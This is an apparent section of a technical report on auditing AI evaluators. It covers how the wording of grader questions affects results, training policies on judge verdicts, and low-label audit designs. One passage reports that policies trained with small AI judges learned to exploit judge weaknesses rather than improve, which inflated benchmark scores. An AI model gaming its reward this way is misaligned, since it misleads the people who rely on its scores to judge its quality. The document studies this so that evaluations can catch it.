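The wording of a grader's question can determine whether an audit finds anything. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) shows this with explanations of why a rule system denied someone's request. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too much money and also owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough to disqualify them. The AI model's explanation mentioned only the money. That reason is true, but a family that acted on it and reapplied would be denied again.

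Arunkumar had three AI graders each rate 2,800 such explanations, which 20 models wrote for denials with more than one reason. The graders rated whether the reasons were true and whether changing the facts mentioned would get the request approved. A program that applied the rules supplied the correct answer to the second question. The last two columns show how well each rating separated explanations that could lead to approval from those that couldn't. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

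| Grader | Reasons rated true | Separation when asked about truth | Separation when asked about the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The graders may have been right to rate so many of the reasons as true, because most of the explanations did cite a real reason for the denial. But the truth of a reason was a poor predictor of whether the explanation would help. An evaluator's rationale can fail in the same way if it makes accurate remarks about both answers but leaves out the decisive error.

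A question about overall quality did nearly as well as the one about the outcome, with scores of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.84, partly because the graders had just considered the outcome. When Arunkumar asked GPT-6 Luna only about quality, on a sample of 700 explanations, its score fell from 0.94 to 0.89.

For an evaluator, the closest equivalent to Arunkumar's question about the outcome is whether the stated reasons are enough to decide which answer is better, or whether something missing would reverse the choice. This will be harder for graders to answer, because Arunkumar's question had written rules and a definite answer. The weak result for Qwen3.8 27B is a reason to test any grader first on cases with known answers. The test requires a small set of gold labels, but an auditor can then use the grader on unlabeled questions.

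### Training a policy on the verdicts

In the most demanding test, the auditor uses the evaluator for its intended purpose by training a policy on its verdicts, then has someone else score the policy's answers. This can expose weaknesses that a fixed set of questions misses, because training pushes the policy toward whatever the evaluator rewards.

Researchers at Meta and Yale ran such a test in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They chose a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the trusted judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges reasoned before scoring and others scored directly. The researchers then used each small judge to train several policies, and used the trusted judge to score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

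A judge's agreement with the trusted judge before policy training did not predict how well the policies trained with it would do. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason scored 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Yet the trusted judge's scores eventually fell for policies trained with the first judge, while they kept rising for policies trained with the second. Even two versions of the smaller reasoning judge, which scored 85.9 and 85.1, had very different effects on the policies trained with them.

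The rising scores were also misleading. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to exploit weaknesses in AI judges instead of answering better. One of these policies also ranked near the top of a public creative-writing benchmark that used a different AI judge. An independent AI judge may therefore share the weaknesses of the one under test, so people need to read some of the answers. Where possible, the auditor should also use tasks that can be checked automatically, such as programming problems with tests.

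This test takes a lot of computing time. By default, the researchers used 32 processors to train each policy and another 32 to run the reasoning judge for about 120 hours, or roughly 7,700 processor-hours in total. Training with a judge that compared pairs of answers took about six times as long. A shorter run might have missed the most important result, because the policies trained with reasoning judges improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and only then began to score much higher.

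A policy receives only the evaluator's reward, so training one doesn't directly test the evaluator's rationales. To find out whether a rationale reward made the verdicts less reliable, an auditor would have to train policies with two evaluators that differ only in whether they were trained with that rationale reward, and repeat each run several times. R-Align found a strong correlation between explanation quality and policy performance, but it compared only seven evaluators.

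### Auditing with few gold labels

Most of these tests can still reveal something when gold labels are scarce, though not always how accurate the evaluator is.

| Test | Main cost | What an auditor can do without gold labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring checkpoints | One judgment and one grading per question for each checkpoint | Compare rationale scores and count contradictory verdicts |
| Editing the judgment | Making the edits and grading both versions | Run the whole test |
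| Editing the answers | People to confirm what each edit changes | Run the whole test |
| Swapping the order | One more judgment per pair | Measure consistency, but not accuracy |
| Attaching labels | Two judgments per pair for each type of label | Run the whole test |
| Training a policy | Thousands of processor-hours for each run | Have people score the policy's answers, or use tasks with automatic checks |

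An auditor can also reduce the labelling needed by first running both checkpoints on unlabelled questions. If each verdict is a choice between two options and the checkpoints agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so the question doesn't affect the difference in accuracy. The auditor only needs to label the questions on which they disagree. In the earlier example, that means labelling about 196 questions instead of 1,960.

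This saving matters most when each label takes an expert's time. TASTE, for instance, has only 92 pairs of research proposals, too few to reliably detect a fall in accuracy smaller than about nine points, even if only 10% of verdicts changed. But the questions on which checkpoints disagree are probably hard, so their labels may contain more errors than usual. The method also measures only the change in accuracy, so it can't detect mistakes that both checkpoints make.
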